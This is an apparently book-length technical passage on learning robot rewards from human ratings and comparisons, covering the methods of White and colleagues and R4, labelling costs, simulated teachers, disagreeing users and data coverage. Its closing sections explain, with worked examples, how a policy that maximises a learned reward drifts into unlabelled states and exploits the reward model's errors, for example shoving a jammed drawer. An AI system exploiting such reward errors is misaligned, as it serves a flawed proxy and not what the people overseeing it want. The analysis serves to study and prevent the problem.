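If people can distinguish only a few levels, a handful of named classes should lose little information compared with a long numerical scale. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked people to sort clips of one to two seconds into such classes, and fitted a neural network to the answers. Nobody knows what return a person means by "good", so the program has to estimate where one class ends and the next begins.

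It first rescales the predicted returns of all the rated clips so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1:

$$\tilde R(\sigma)=\frac{\hat R(\sigma)-\hat R_{\min}}{\hat R_{\max}-\hat R_{\min}}$$

The program then sets the class boundaries by counting labels. Suppose a person has rated ten clips, four of them bad, three neutral and three good. The program sorts the clips from lowest to highest predicted return and puts the first boundary halfway between the returns of the fourth and fifth clips. If those are 0.38 and 0.42, the boundary is 0.4. The second boundary goes halfway between the seventh and eighth, so returns of 0.66 and 0.74 would put it at 0.7. Each range contains as many clips as the person put in that class, though not necessarily the same clips. Counting also allows for strict and lenient raters, who use the classes in different proportions.

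With boundaries B₀ = 0 up to B_n = 1, the probability that the person puts a clip in class i is

$$Q_i=\frac{e^{-k(\tilde R-B_i)(\tilde R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}e^{-k(\tilde R-B_j)(\tilde R-B_{j+1})}}$$

A higher k means the ratings are less noisy. The product in the exponent is negative only for the class whose boundaries the return lies between, which makes that exponent positive and gives that class the highest probability. With boundaries 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, a k of 30 and a return of 0.5, the three exponents are −1.5, 0.6 and −3. The probabilities are about 0.11 for bad, 0.87 for neutral and 0.02 for good.

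Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as for comparisons, with more possible answers. If the person rates this clip neutral, the loss is 0.14. If they rate it good, the loss is 3.74, and training raises the clip's predicted return.

Only the classes between the lowest and highest are most probable near the middle of their ranges, because the square of the return appears in every exponent and cancels out. White and colleagues describe every class as most probable in the middle. In the example, the probability of "neutral" peaks at a return of 0.54, close to the middle of its range, while the probability of "bad" keeps rising as the return falls to 0. The loss therefore pushes neutral clips towards one return, bad clips towards the lowest return and good clips towards the highest.

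With a k of 1, the probabilities in the example become 0.33, 0.35 and 0.31, as if the person chose almost at random. Yet 1 gave the highest average in four of six combinations of task and number of classes when Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tested values from 0.1 to 10 in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used a simulated teacher that made no errors, so k can't simply measure the rater's noise. Some of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs, and Rose and colleagues present the work as unfinished.

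### How many classes

To find a good number of classes, one of White's team rated clips of Cheetah, a simulated running robot, using every number of classes from two to eight, with three runs for each. Three to seven classes gave better results than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that with too many classes, a rater can't give each one a clear meaning. That explanation is plausible and fits Miller's range, but the result comes from one expert rater and 21 runs.

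Results with simulated teachers were less consistent. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, more classes helped, and ratings with five or six classes led to better results than the same number of comparisons. On Quadruped, which has four legs, two or three classes did better than comparisons, but adding more made the results worse. White and colleagues suspect that this decline occurred because they spaced the class boundaries evenly over the possible returns.

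Rose and colleagues attribute the imbalance between rating classes to when the ratings are collected. People usually rate clips early in training, when the robot moves more or less at random, so some classes receive many clips and others almost none. Dividing the scale into more classes makes the imbalance worse.

White and colleagues also recruited 20 people with no experience of the tasks. Each spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order. Ratings led to policies similar to or better than those from comparisons on Cheetah and on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Both methods taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Participants found ratings less demanding and less frustrating, although they liked the two methods equally. They also gave more ratings than comparisons in the same time, so the result doesn't show that one rating is more useful than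 one comparison.

The study used only two classes, good and bad, so it shows that novices can train a robot with the simplest kind of rating. It did not test whether novices benefit from the extra levels.

### Ranking the classes instead of locating them

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, dispense with boundaries altogether. Their method, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), uses only the order of the classes. The program draws one rated clip from each class, predicts the clips' returns and ranks them, with 0 for the lowest. If the reward model is right, each clip's rank equals its class number. The loss is the average squared difference between them:

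$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\hat{\mathrm{rank}}(\tau_i)-c(\tau_i)\big)^2$$

Suppose a person rates three clips 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The model ranks the best clip correctly but swaps the other two, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

Ordinary ranks are hard to train on because a small change in a predicted return usually leaves every rank the same, so the loss can't be used to work out which way to adjust the model. R4 instead uses *soft ranks*, which stay close to the ordinary ranks but change smoothly as the returns change. The program repeats the draw 64 times for each update.

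Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest possible loss are exactly those that rank every rated clip above every clip from a lower class. White's loss lacks this property because it draws neutral clips towards a single return, so it can penalise the person's true reward function if neutral clips differ in quality.

The proof assumes that the person has a fixed reward function and sorts clips by it without errors, that the reward model can represent this function, and that the ranking is exact. A second version allows each soft rank to be off by up to about 0.45 with three classes and 0.31 with ten. Real raters make errors, but Kharyal and colleagues show that the loss pulls a clip's rank towards its average rating, so the order still comes out right if better clips get higher ratings on average.

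Even with perfect ratings, a learned reward function is guaranteed to rank only the rated clips correctly. Many reward functions can rank those clips correctly and still assign different rewards to everything else the robot might do.

### Tests of R4

The first set of tests used offline labelling by a simulated teacher, with five runs per method. The second set used human teachers. The figures below are average final returns, measured with each task's true reward, and higher is better.

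| Ratings from | Task | R4 | Method of White and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated teacher | Reacher (move an arm to a target) | −19.9 | −39.1 |
| Simulated teacher | Balance a double pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 |
| Simulated teacher | Half Cheetah (run) | 3,638 | 1,746 |
| People | Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| People | Hopper (hop forward on one leg) | 1,410 | 724 |

With the simulated teacher, R4 was significantly better on each task by one of two measures, either the final return or the average return over training. On the double pendulum, the difference in final return was not significant. Kharyal and colleagues also used the double pendulum to test the effect of rating errors, moving a share of the ratings up or down one class. R4 with 80% of its ratings moved did about as well as White's method with 10% moved.

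They also tested online labelling on six tasks, again with a simulated teacher, and compared R4 with White's method and three methods that learn from comparisons. R4 had the highest average final return on five tasks, and White's method was slightly ahead on the sixth, in which a four-legged robot runs. R4 did not differ significantly from White's method on either of the two four-legged tasks.

Kharyal and colleagues probably overstate the evidence for R4 when they report that its final return was significantly higher than that of all four other methods on four tasks. For the walking task, they give a p-value of 0.005 for the difference between R4's return of 737 and another method's 627, although each method had only five runs and the runs varied by nearly 200 points. A p-value that small suggests the test counted individual episodes as separate evidence. In their figures for the whole learning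 curve, R4 is significantly better than all four methods on only one task, in which a humanoid learns to stand.

The simulated teacher was also an unusually good rater. For the first 40 ratings on the walking task, it chose among 16 classes without a mistake. Sixteen classes allow up to 4 bits per rating, slightly above the top of Miller's range, and are twice as many as White's expert tried. Kharyal and colleagues counted a rating and a comparison equally, although a comparison requires watching two clips.

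R4 also collected ratings more often at the start, and it took a third of its clips from the runs with the highest predicted returns and the rest from the other runs. In two of three tasks, it did about as well without these additions. Giving the competing methods a similar schedule left their results unchanged or made them worse.

Kharyal and colleagues recruited eight participants for the test with people. Seven rated 159 clips of Reacher and six rated 115 clips of Hopper, from which the researchers drew 100 ratings per person and task. Participants could choose how many classes to use, skip a clip, or extend the scale downwards if they saw a clip worse than any before. They used between 4 and 12 classes, and some classes contained only one clip.

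R4 did significantly better than White's method on both tasks, and on Reacher it did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones. The human results are better evidence than the simulations because the ratings were uneven and each person used the scale differently. But seven of the eight participants had a background in computing, machine learning or AI. The instructions also described what better and worse behaviour looked like, from falling over at once to several hops in a row. Hopper clips were shorter when the robot fell, so a reward model could do quite well just by giving a positive reward for every step, which makes the task easier than it looks for both methods.

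Most importantly, the participants rated fixed recordings, so the study did not test human ratings during training, when the robot's behaviour depends on the ratings given so far. Kharyal and colleagues made the recordings by training a robot on the true reward and saving its behaviour along the way, so the clips ranged from clumsy to skilled. Someone who needs a learned reward could not make recordings this way, because they have no true reward to train the robot on.

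### Ratings against comparisons

Christiano and colleagues provided the strongest early evidence against ratings. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the simulated robot tasks, and this was their main reason for using comparisons. They also fitted a reward model to segment scores, which worked much worse than fitting one to comparisons on the robot tasks, though neither was consistently better on video games.

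In that experiment, a simulated teacher supplied each segment's exact total reward, so inconsistent human scoring can't explain the result. Christiano and colleagues think the totals were hard to predict because the rewards varied greatly in size. For the games, they had reduced each reward roughly to its sign. The result is therefore evidence against fitting raw numbers with a neural network, but much weaker evidence against using classes or ranks, which don't require the model to reproduce a number. Daniel and colleagues successfully fitted raw numbers, but with few features and a scale of fixed length.

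A person rating two bad clips can also mark both as bad, but a person comparing them can only pick the less bad one or declare a tie. White and colleagues argue that comparisons therefore give a program no way to measure how close its behavior is to what the person wants.

However, their own reward model discards much of this information. Rescaling the returns to run from 0 to 1 removes any constant added to every reward, at least when clips have equal length. R4's ranks also remove it. Both methods reduce a rating of "bad" to "worse than the clips in higher classes", so the rewards still have no meaningful zero.

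Wu, White and colleagues (2025) use ratings more directly in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*. They train the policy on the learned reward and also push it away from the behaviour in every rating class except the highest, most strongly from the worst. Comparisons between two clips could not be used this way, because the losing clip may still be good. They report better results on simulated tasks than with White's method.

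Ratings can also supply many comparisons at once. If a person sorts 100 clips into four rating classes of 25, the ratings order 3,750 pairs of clips. Those pairs are not independent, but collecting them one by one would take far longer. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these pairs would show how much of R4's advantage comes from its loss and how much from the ratings. Kharyal and colleagues did not include this baseline.

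All this depends on people using the classes fairly evenly. If 90% of clips are bad and the rest split equally between neutral and good, a rating carries at most 0.57 bits on average, less than a well-chosen comparison. White and colleagues warn that the imbalance can grow during long training as more clips fall into the same class. R4 draws equally from every class, which keeps rare classes from disappearing. But a clip that is alone in its class is then used in every draw, so one careless rating can have as much influence as all the careful ratings in another class combined.

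A rater's standards also drift. Someone who has watched a robot fall over for half an hour may call its first step good, and an hour later call the same step bad. Comparisons avoid most of this drift because the person judges both clips at the same moment. Kharyal and colleagues simulate the drift by starting with fine distinctions between poor clips and later merging them into one low class. This works for a simulated teacher because its remaining boundaries stay fixed, but a person's boundaries may move, and the program has no record of when. People also use rating scales differently, and Kharyal and colleagues caution against comparing raw ratings from different participants in their data.

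A rating doesn't distinguish between clips in the same class. This matters most late in training, when nearly everything the robot does is good and the person wants it to be slightly better. For future work, White and colleagues propose starting with ratings, to learn roughly what is good and bad, and then switching to comparisons between similar clips.

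## What the labels cost

The time a person spends watching a clip and pressing a key is the easiest part of labelling to measure. A label count leaves out the work needed to run the robot, reset it after each attempt, record its behaviour in a form that people can watch, explain the task and find the wrong answers. It also doesn't reflect that raters get tired, which makes their answers less reliable.

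### Time and money per label

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors, who took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average. The 700 comparisons for a simulated robot task therefore took between 35 minutes and an hour, and the 5,500 for a video game took about five hours. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents each. A day's computing for one game, on a rented machine with one graphics processor, cost about $25. They argued that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as labelling.

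That argument depends on raters being fast and cheap. The $36 estimate uses the minimum wage and covers only the time spent answering. The 20 novices in the study by White and colleagues averaged 8.7 comparisons a minute, or 6.9 seconds each. At their speed, 5,000 comparisons would take 9.6 hours and cost about $69 at the same wage. If the task needs an expert, the cost could be many times higher.

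White's participants gave 14.03 ratings a minute, or one every 4.3 seconds. The time difference between comparisons and ratings was largest for Cheetah, the running robot, where a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. White and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs of clips that looked very similar. The difference was smaller for the swimming robot and the backflip.

Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons a minute, but this does not mean that ratings are 60% more efficient. Each comparison shows two clips, so participants saw about 17 clips a minute when comparing and 14 when rating. Both kinds of answer had only two possible values, so each answer could carry at most one bit. Comparisons could therefore provide up to 8.7 bits a minute, and ratings up to 14 if the clips were evenly split between good and bad. If nine in ten clips were bad, ratings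 could provide at most 6.6 bits a minute, which is below the maximum for comparisons.

A finer scale could change this, because a rating with five equally common classes could carry 2.3 bits and would be worth having even if it took twice as long. However, White and colleagues did not time their novices on more than two classes.

### How much of the robot's experience people judge

At 14.03 ratings a minute, a participant can rate about 421 segments in the half-hour session. White and colleagues trained each policy for 4 million steps, or 80,000 segments of 50 steps. People therefore rated about 0.5% of the robot's experience, and rating all of it would have taken 95 hours. Comparisons cover slightly more, since the 261 made in half an hour include 522 segments, or 0.65%. Showing every segment once would take 77 hours.

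Raters saw a similar share of the training in Christiano's video games, although they worked about ten times as long. Each of the 5,500 comparisons showed two clips of 25 steps, so people saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a training run, or 0.55%. At 15 steps a second, the whole run is about 926 hours of play.

A small sample can be enough if it is representative, which is how an opinion poll of a thousand people can describe a country of millions. But the 0.5% that White's participants rated came entirely from the early part of training. They gave all their labels in the first half hour, and the policy then trained without new ones until it reached 4 million steps.

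### Instructions and waiting

Raters need to understand the task for their answers to be useful. Christiano's contractors got a short description of each task and a guide to good and bad behaviour, and played each video game for five minutes before judging it. White and colleagues showed their novices sample videos of good and bad behaviour and offered a practice round. Even so, one Cheetah trial with ratings ended with a score below −10, while the others usually finished above 20. White and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand the task.

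Another plot shows only the three best participants on each task, and there ratings beat comparisons more clearly. It leaves out the other four of the seven people who tried each task, but a labelling budget has to cover them too.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) made the largest effort to instruct ordinary raters. For *Uni-RLHF*, they built a labelling platform and hired about 100 crowd workers with no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning, who gave 2,000 comparisons per task. Each clip in the walking and maze tasks lasted four seconds, so watching every pair once, side by side, takes at least 2.2 hours per task.

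The written instructions for workers are detailed. For a simulated car on a three-lane road, a worker first checks whether only one of the two cars reached the end, or whether only one crashed or left the road. If that doesn't decide it, a car that is more than 3 metres per second faster wins. Otherwise, the worker compares how long each car stayed in the correct lane, and may declare a tie if those times are about the same and the speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second.

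These rules are similar to a hand-written reward function, which the labels were supposed to replace, but instructions can rely on common sense. Yuan and colleagues could tell workers to mark down a robot that was "walking abnormally" without defining this in terms of joint angles. Their hand-written reward for the driving tasks had eight components and took several rounds of adjustment. The driving instructions probably took less work, but they still took some.

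The instructions also told workers that the walking robots should use as little energy as possible, but workers can't judge energy use from a clip any better than they can judge torque. The detailed rules cover only posture, stability and distance, so the labels can contain little information about energy use.

Online labelling adds waiting time because the robot has to train between batches of questions. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) had 16 people each test two methods. The budget was 40 comparisons for swinging up a pendulum and 48 for balancing a pole on a cart, and a trial took between an hour and an hour and a half. At the speed of White's novices, making 48 comparisons for each of the two methods would take 11 minutes altogether, so most of the trial presumably went on instructions and waiting.

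Raters also have to be available while the robot is learning. Christiano's contractors booked time slots in a spreadsheet, and sometimes had to wait because the server had run out of clips. One contractor didn't keep to the schedule, which made the hopping robot's progress irregular. Christiano and colleagues suspect that uneven labelling also hurt the results on video games, because it concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the state space.

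### Wrong answers and tired raters

Yuan and colleagues tried to prevent errors before fitting the reward model. They gave workers five examples with explanations, mixed in questions that experts had already answered, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They tested these steps on a task in which a car turns left at a junction, with five workers judging 100 trajectories under each condition. Both the examples and the filter increased agreement with the experts, which reached 98%.

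That figure applies to one task with unusually explicit rules, and only to the labels left after filtering, though the researchers also had to pay for the ones they discarded. Accuracy is still worth paying for because it increases the information each comparison can carry, from at most 0.53 bits when one answer in ten is wrong at random to at most 0.86 bits when one in fifty is. The same number of questions then yields about 60% more information.

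Asking several people the same question is a less efficient remedy. If each rater independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of three is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But the vote carries at most 0.82 bits, while answers to three different questions could carry up to 1.6 bits for the same price. Repetition is more useful for finding a rater who has misunderstood the task and makes the same mistake every time, though a few questions with known answers can do this at a lower cost.

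There is less evidence about fatigue. White and colleagues gave participants a ten-minute break between sessions and describe attention and fatigue as an unsolved problem. Participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study reported an average workload of only 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7 after rating clips. This suggests that a session of about a hundred ratings is not very tiring, but making 5,500 comparisons at 3 to 5 seconds each may be much more so.

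People's attention may also fade as the robot gets better. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied a different arrangement, in which an expert watches a simulated vehicle or robot live and takes control when it makes a mistake. They found that delays occurred naturally, sometimes because the expert did not react in time and sometimes because the expert waited to see whether the system would recover. A person rating recorded clips can pause or watch again, so their lapses may matter less. But a rater who has seen fifty good clips in a row could easily miss a small fault in the next one.

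### Physical robots

Christiano and colleagues point out that running the agent often takes far fewer resources than asking a person about it. This is true in simulation, where a program can run many copies of a robot faster than real time and reset them instantly. A physical robot moves at its own speed, wears out and usually needs someone nearby. White's clips of 50 steps lasted one to two seconds, so at that rate a physical robot would have to move continuously for 22 to 44 hours to complete 4 million steps. A half-hour labelling session would add little to that time.

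In Daniel and colleagues' grasping experiment, each trial took 150 attempts, and the expert rated as few as six of them. If a person needed ten seconds to put the box back after each attempt, resetting would take 25 minutes, while six ratings at the speed of White's novices would take less than half a minute. Reducing the number of ratings from six to three would save almost no time, but a better reward model might save many attempts. Hours of practice can also damage the hardware, as in the trial in which the thumb joint broke.

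Recent work with physical arms uses more labels, but Torne and colleagues still needed only a few hundred pairs per task. Their annotators watched complete recordings, which take much longer to judge than clips of a second or two. If, for illustration, a recording lasts 30 seconds and people watch each pair once, side by side, the 295 pairs for the toast task take about two and a half hours, and the 1,500 pairs for the version with one overall preference take twelve and a half. Asking several questions about one pair can take less time than asking one question about several pairs because people watch fewer recordings.

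A method that needs few answers from each user can also require a lot of work up front. Hirota and colleagues had to collect hundreds of trajectories and sentences before anyone could give feedback in their toy kitchen. That work makes sense if many people will use the same robot in similar kitchens. For a single user, asking more questions would probably be less work.

### Simulated teachers and real people

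Most label counts in robotics come from simulated teachers. Zhu and colleagues note that most research on preference learning for robots uses them because people cost too much, apart from a few demonstrations of behaviours such as lifting a leg. Muslimani and Taylor reviewed 45 preference-learning studies published from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half had tested their methods with people other than the authors, and only 41% of those included non-experts, which comes to at most nine of the 45 studies.

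When researchers recruit people, they may also choose easier tasks. Muslimani and Taylor chose the pendulum and the pole on a cart because a few dozen comparisons were enough. White and colleagues gave their simulated teacher 1,000 queries for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped. At the speed of White and colleagues' novices, a person would need nearly two and a half hours to give 2,000 ratings and nearly four hours to make 2,000 comparisons.

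The usual simulated teacher always prefers the segment with the higher true return, however small the difference. Christiano and colleagues compared such labels with human ones. On the robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as simulated labels and equally efficient, with one exception. On most video games, human labels did as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often matched a simulated teacher that had given 40% fewer labels. If these results held for other tasks, a method that needs 1,000 simulated comparisons might need between 1,000 and 2,000 from people. This is a rough estimate at best, because each task had only one run with human labels.

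The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, which learned significantly better from people. The instructions told raters to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which gave the policy useful guidance early on. In the racing game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, which helped for a similar reason. Human labels can therefore work better than the true reward when the true reward gives an untrained policy little to learn from. They worked badly for the game Qbert, where the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

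In 2021, Kimin Lee and colleagues made simulated teachers more realistic by giving them human faults in B-Pref, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning. The teachers can choose at random more often when two segments are close in reward, give the wrong answer at a fixed rate, skip pairs in which neither segment is good, declare ties, or weight the end of a segment more heavily. A researcher can then test how well a method works with each fault, at almost no cost.

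A simulated teacher that makes mistakes is a much better test than a perfect one, but its faults are ones that a programmer thought of and can switch on separately. It also starts from the true reward and departs from it, unlike a person who misunderstands the instructions or cares about something the reward leaves out. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work that found high rates of disagreement between simulated and human labels.

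They also compared the two kinds of label directly, using policies that learned from fixed recordings. In the table, "built-in reward" means a policy trained on the task's own reward function. Scores for the robot tasks are averages over nine sets of recordings, and a score of 100 is expert performance. IQL and TD3BC are algorithms for learning a policy from recordings.

| Task | Built-in reward | Simulated teacher | Crowd workers |
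|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks, IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot tasks, TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| Breakout (game score) | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Qbert (game score) | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |
| Car turning left (success) | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Car avoiding others that cut in (success) | 85% | 81% | 80% |

Crowd labels were clearly better in Breakout and for the left turn. Yuan and colleagues suggest that simulated teachers are short-sighted, while people can anticipate where the events in a clip are leading. On the robot tasks, crowd and simulated labels worked equally well with IQL, but crowd labels did much worse with TD3BC. These robot results used a simple neural network as the reward model. With a transformer, which can take earlier steps into account, TD3BC did better with crowd labels, scoring 71.8 against 63.3 with simulated ones. So the choice of network and algorithm can matter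 as much as who gave the labels.

These comparisons also rest on only three runs each, and they may not reveal bad labels. A policy that learns from recordings of skilled behaviour can do well by copying them, even if the labels produced a poor reward model. Yuan and colleagues avoided expert recordings of video games for this reason, but a third of their robot data included some.

Researchers usually score both kinds of label by the built-in reward, which puts people at a disadvantage whenever they want something else. Kharyal's participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Kharyal's team sees this as a sign that people notice things the reward leaves out, but the participants could equally have been inconsistent. Asking people to rate some clips twice would help distinguish the two explanations, because a real preference should produce similar ratings both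 times.

### When users want different things

When users disagree about what good behaviour is, a single reward model treats the disagreement as noise. Suppose that 60 of 100 people prefer a fast robot and 40 a careful one, and each of them answers every question consistently. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a 0.6 probability of preferring the fast robot, or a difference in return of only 0.41. A single person who slightly preferred the fast robot and chose it 60% of the time would produce the same fit. The trained policy is fast for everyone, so the 40 people who wanted a careful robot don't benefit from the labels they gave.

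Error filters can have the same effect. Yuan's workers reached 98% agreement with experts partly because the researchers removed labels that disagreed too often. This is sensible when the question is whether a car crashed, but if workers are asked how cautiously a robot should move near a child, some of the discarded answers may be honest preferences. None of the human-subject studies in Muslimani and Taylor's review gave enough demographic information to show whose preferences the reward models had learned.

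Fitting a separate reward model for each person avoids averaging their preferences, but leaves fewer labels for each model. If 100 users share a total of 2,000 comparisons, each model gets 20. That may be enough for a model with a few features, as in the mini-golf experiment, where 15 well-chosen questions worked well. It is far fewer than the 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected to train a neural network for one robot task. Someone would also have to test 100 policies before letting them control a robot near people.

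Grouping users with similar preferences is a compromise. Four equal groups would supply 500 comparisons each and require testing only four policies. A minority would still be poorly served, because a group with 5% of the users would supply only 100 comparisons and get the least reliable reward model.

Placing a new user in an existing group can take only a few answers. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and people answer as their group does 90% of the time on questions that divide the two. After three answers that all favour the same group, the odds are 729 to 1 that the person belongs to it. Discovering the groups takes many more answers, because the program has to separate real differences in taste from careless answers when each person has given only a few.

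Another approach is to ask questions that people with different tastes can agree on. Yuan and colleagues had crowd workers compare clips of a simulated walking robot on speed, stride, torso height, which leg it favoured and how human it looked. The researchers trained a policy that takes a desired level of each attribute as input. When they changed the desired levels every 200 steps, the robot's speed and height changed to match.

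People who disagree about how fast a robot should walk can still agree on which of two robots is faster, so they can share the same labels. Each user then only has to choose five settings. The workers give five answers per pair, but they can base all of them on the same two clips. The approach works less well for an attribute such as looking human, where people may disagree about the comparison itself. It also can't help a user who cares about an attribute that isn't on the list.

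## Why labels miss much of the state space, and what goes wrong there

A person can judge only behaviour that the robot has already produced. If an arm has never lifted a cup, nobody can compare two ways of carrying one, so the reward model has no evidence about carrying. An untrained policy moves the robot more or less at random and reaches few of the states that matter for its task, so many early clips show equally useless behaviour.

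*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports an extreme form of this problem in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two video games in which points are rare and hard to reach. Agents that learned only from comparisons made no progress in either game. In many pairs, neither clip contained any points, so the simulated teacher could only label them equal.

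### Why coverage stays partial

People often judge less than 1% of the behaviour a robot produces, so their labels cover very little of the state space. As a rough estimate, an arm with seven joints, each at one of ten positions, has ten million configurations. A thousand labelled segments of 50 steps contain 50,000 steps, so they cover at most 0.5% of those configurations. The real share is much smaller, because an arm hardly moves between one step and the next, and a clip of a second or two may show only a handful of these coarse positions. Including ten speeds for each joint raises the total to 10¹⁴ combinations, and that still leaves out any objects the arm handles.

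Most of those configurations don't matter. An arm that sets a table never needs to fold behind its base, and a wrong reward for that posture does no harm as long as no policy reaches it. The labels do need to represent the states the policy visits, and those states change during training.

Early clips show missed grasps and spilled drinks. A better policy spends its time holding full cups, which few of those clips contain. Changes to the robot can also lead it into states that few early clips show, as when the grasping robot's thumb joint broke.

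Raters widen these gaps by working at uneven rates. In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, people labelled clips about every six hours, or about every 1.2 million agent steps, while the simulated teacher answered every 100,000 steps. A policy can change a great deal between human labelling sessions, and it trains on a reward model that has no labels for its latest behaviour. A contractor who answers hundreds of queries in one sitting and none the next day gives one stage of training many labels and the next almost none.

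People also can't see some quantities, such as torque, no matter how many clips they watch. Christiano and colleagues could drop torque from the true reward of their simulated tasks, but the owner of a real robot may care about it because high torque can wear out the motors.

### What a reward model can infer

A reward model scores every state, labelled or not, by extending patterns in the labels. If, for example, the true reward is a weighted sum of two features, and the labels include states in which the features vary separately, a modest number of comparisons determines both weights. The model is then right everywhere, even in states far from any that people judged, so counting configurations makes the problem look worse than it is in such cases.

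Generalisation can't supply a distinction that is missing from the labels. Suppose a robot is learning to close a drawer. Feature a measures how far the drawer has moved, b measures how hard the robot pushes, and the person's true reward is 2a − b. In every labelled clip, the drawer runs smoothly and moves in proportion to the push, so a equals b. The true reward in those states is therefore 2a − a = a. A reward model of 0.5a + 0.5b also equals a there, so it predicts every label as well as the true reward does.

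| State | a | b | True reward, 2a − b | Reward model, 0.5a + 0.5b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled: gentle push, drawer moves a little | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labelled: firm push, drawer moves further | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unlabelled: hard push, drawer jammed | 0 | 4 | −4 | 2 |

The reward model gives the jammed drawer a score of 2 and the gentle push a score of 1, although the person would much prefer the gentle push. Given a choice between the two, a policy trained on this model would shove at the jammed drawer.

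Any model of the form wa + (1 − w)b fits the labels equally well, so something other than the labels must determine w. The usual penalty on large weights favours 0.5 and 0.5, whose squares add up to 0.5, over the true weights, 2 and −1, whose squares add up to 5. More comparisons of smooth drawers would not correct this, however many were collected. A single comparison between the jammed drawer and the gentle push would probably reveal the mistake, because the reward model gives a 0.73 probability that a person will prefer the jammed drawer, while someone who chooses by the true reward does so less than 1% of the time.

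*Causal confusion* occurs when a model relies on a correlation that merely happens to hold in its training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion* when it occurs in reward learning. Causal confusion can occur even when the reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, agents rewarded for getting the coin can learn to run to the right instead, because the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

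### The coverage ratio

A simple calculation shows how far accuracy on labelled states carries over to the states a policy visits. Let μ(s, a) be how often a state and action appear in the labelled data, and d^π(s, a) how often policy π visits them. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) uses the largest ratio between the two as a measure of coverage:

$$C^{\pi}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

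Now let e(s, a) be the size of the reward model's error. Multiplying and dividing by μ gives a bound on the average error under the policy:

$$\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,e(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\,\mu(s,a)\,e(s,a)\ \le\ C^{\pi}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,e(s,a)$$

The average error under the policy is at most the coverage ratio times the average error on the labelled data. Suppose a robot arm moves freely in 99% of the labelled steps and touches a glass in 1%, but the trained policy touches the glass in half of its steps. The coverage ratio is 0.5/0.01, or 50. If the reward model is exact for free movement and wrong by 2 for touching the glass, its average error is 0.02 on the labelled data and 1 under the policy, exactly 50 times as large.

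If no label shows the arm touching the glass but the policy sometimes touches it, the ratio of how often contact occurs under the policy to how often it occurs in the labelled data is infinite. The reward model may still be right about the glass, but we can't infer that from its accuracy on the labelled data.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a related result that Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 for policies learned from fixed recordings. The data needed to get close to the best policy grows in proportion to that policy's coverage ratio, as long as the ratio is finite. If it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the policy that made the recordings.

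### Why training seeks out the errors

A finite ratio for the best policy isn't enough when an ordinary learning algorithm simply maximises the predicted reward. Let J be a policy's true expected return and Ĵ the return that the reward model predicts. If π* is the best policy and π̂ is the policy that maximises the predicted return, then Ĵ(π̂) is at least as large as Ĵ(π*), and it follows that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

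The left side is the *regret*, or how much worse the trained policy is than the best one. The first bracket is how much the reward model underestimates the best policy's return, and the second is how much it overestimates the trained policy's return. Labels on good behaviour can keep the first bracket small. But training searches for the policy with the highest predicted return, which can be high because the policy is good or because the model overestimates it.

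A larger search makes this overvaluation worse. Suppose several unlabelled behaviours are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The behaviour with the highest score is overvalued by about 1.5 on average among ten such behaviours, and by about 3.2 among a thousand. Reward exploitation arises in this way, and it requires only ordinary errors and a thorough search.

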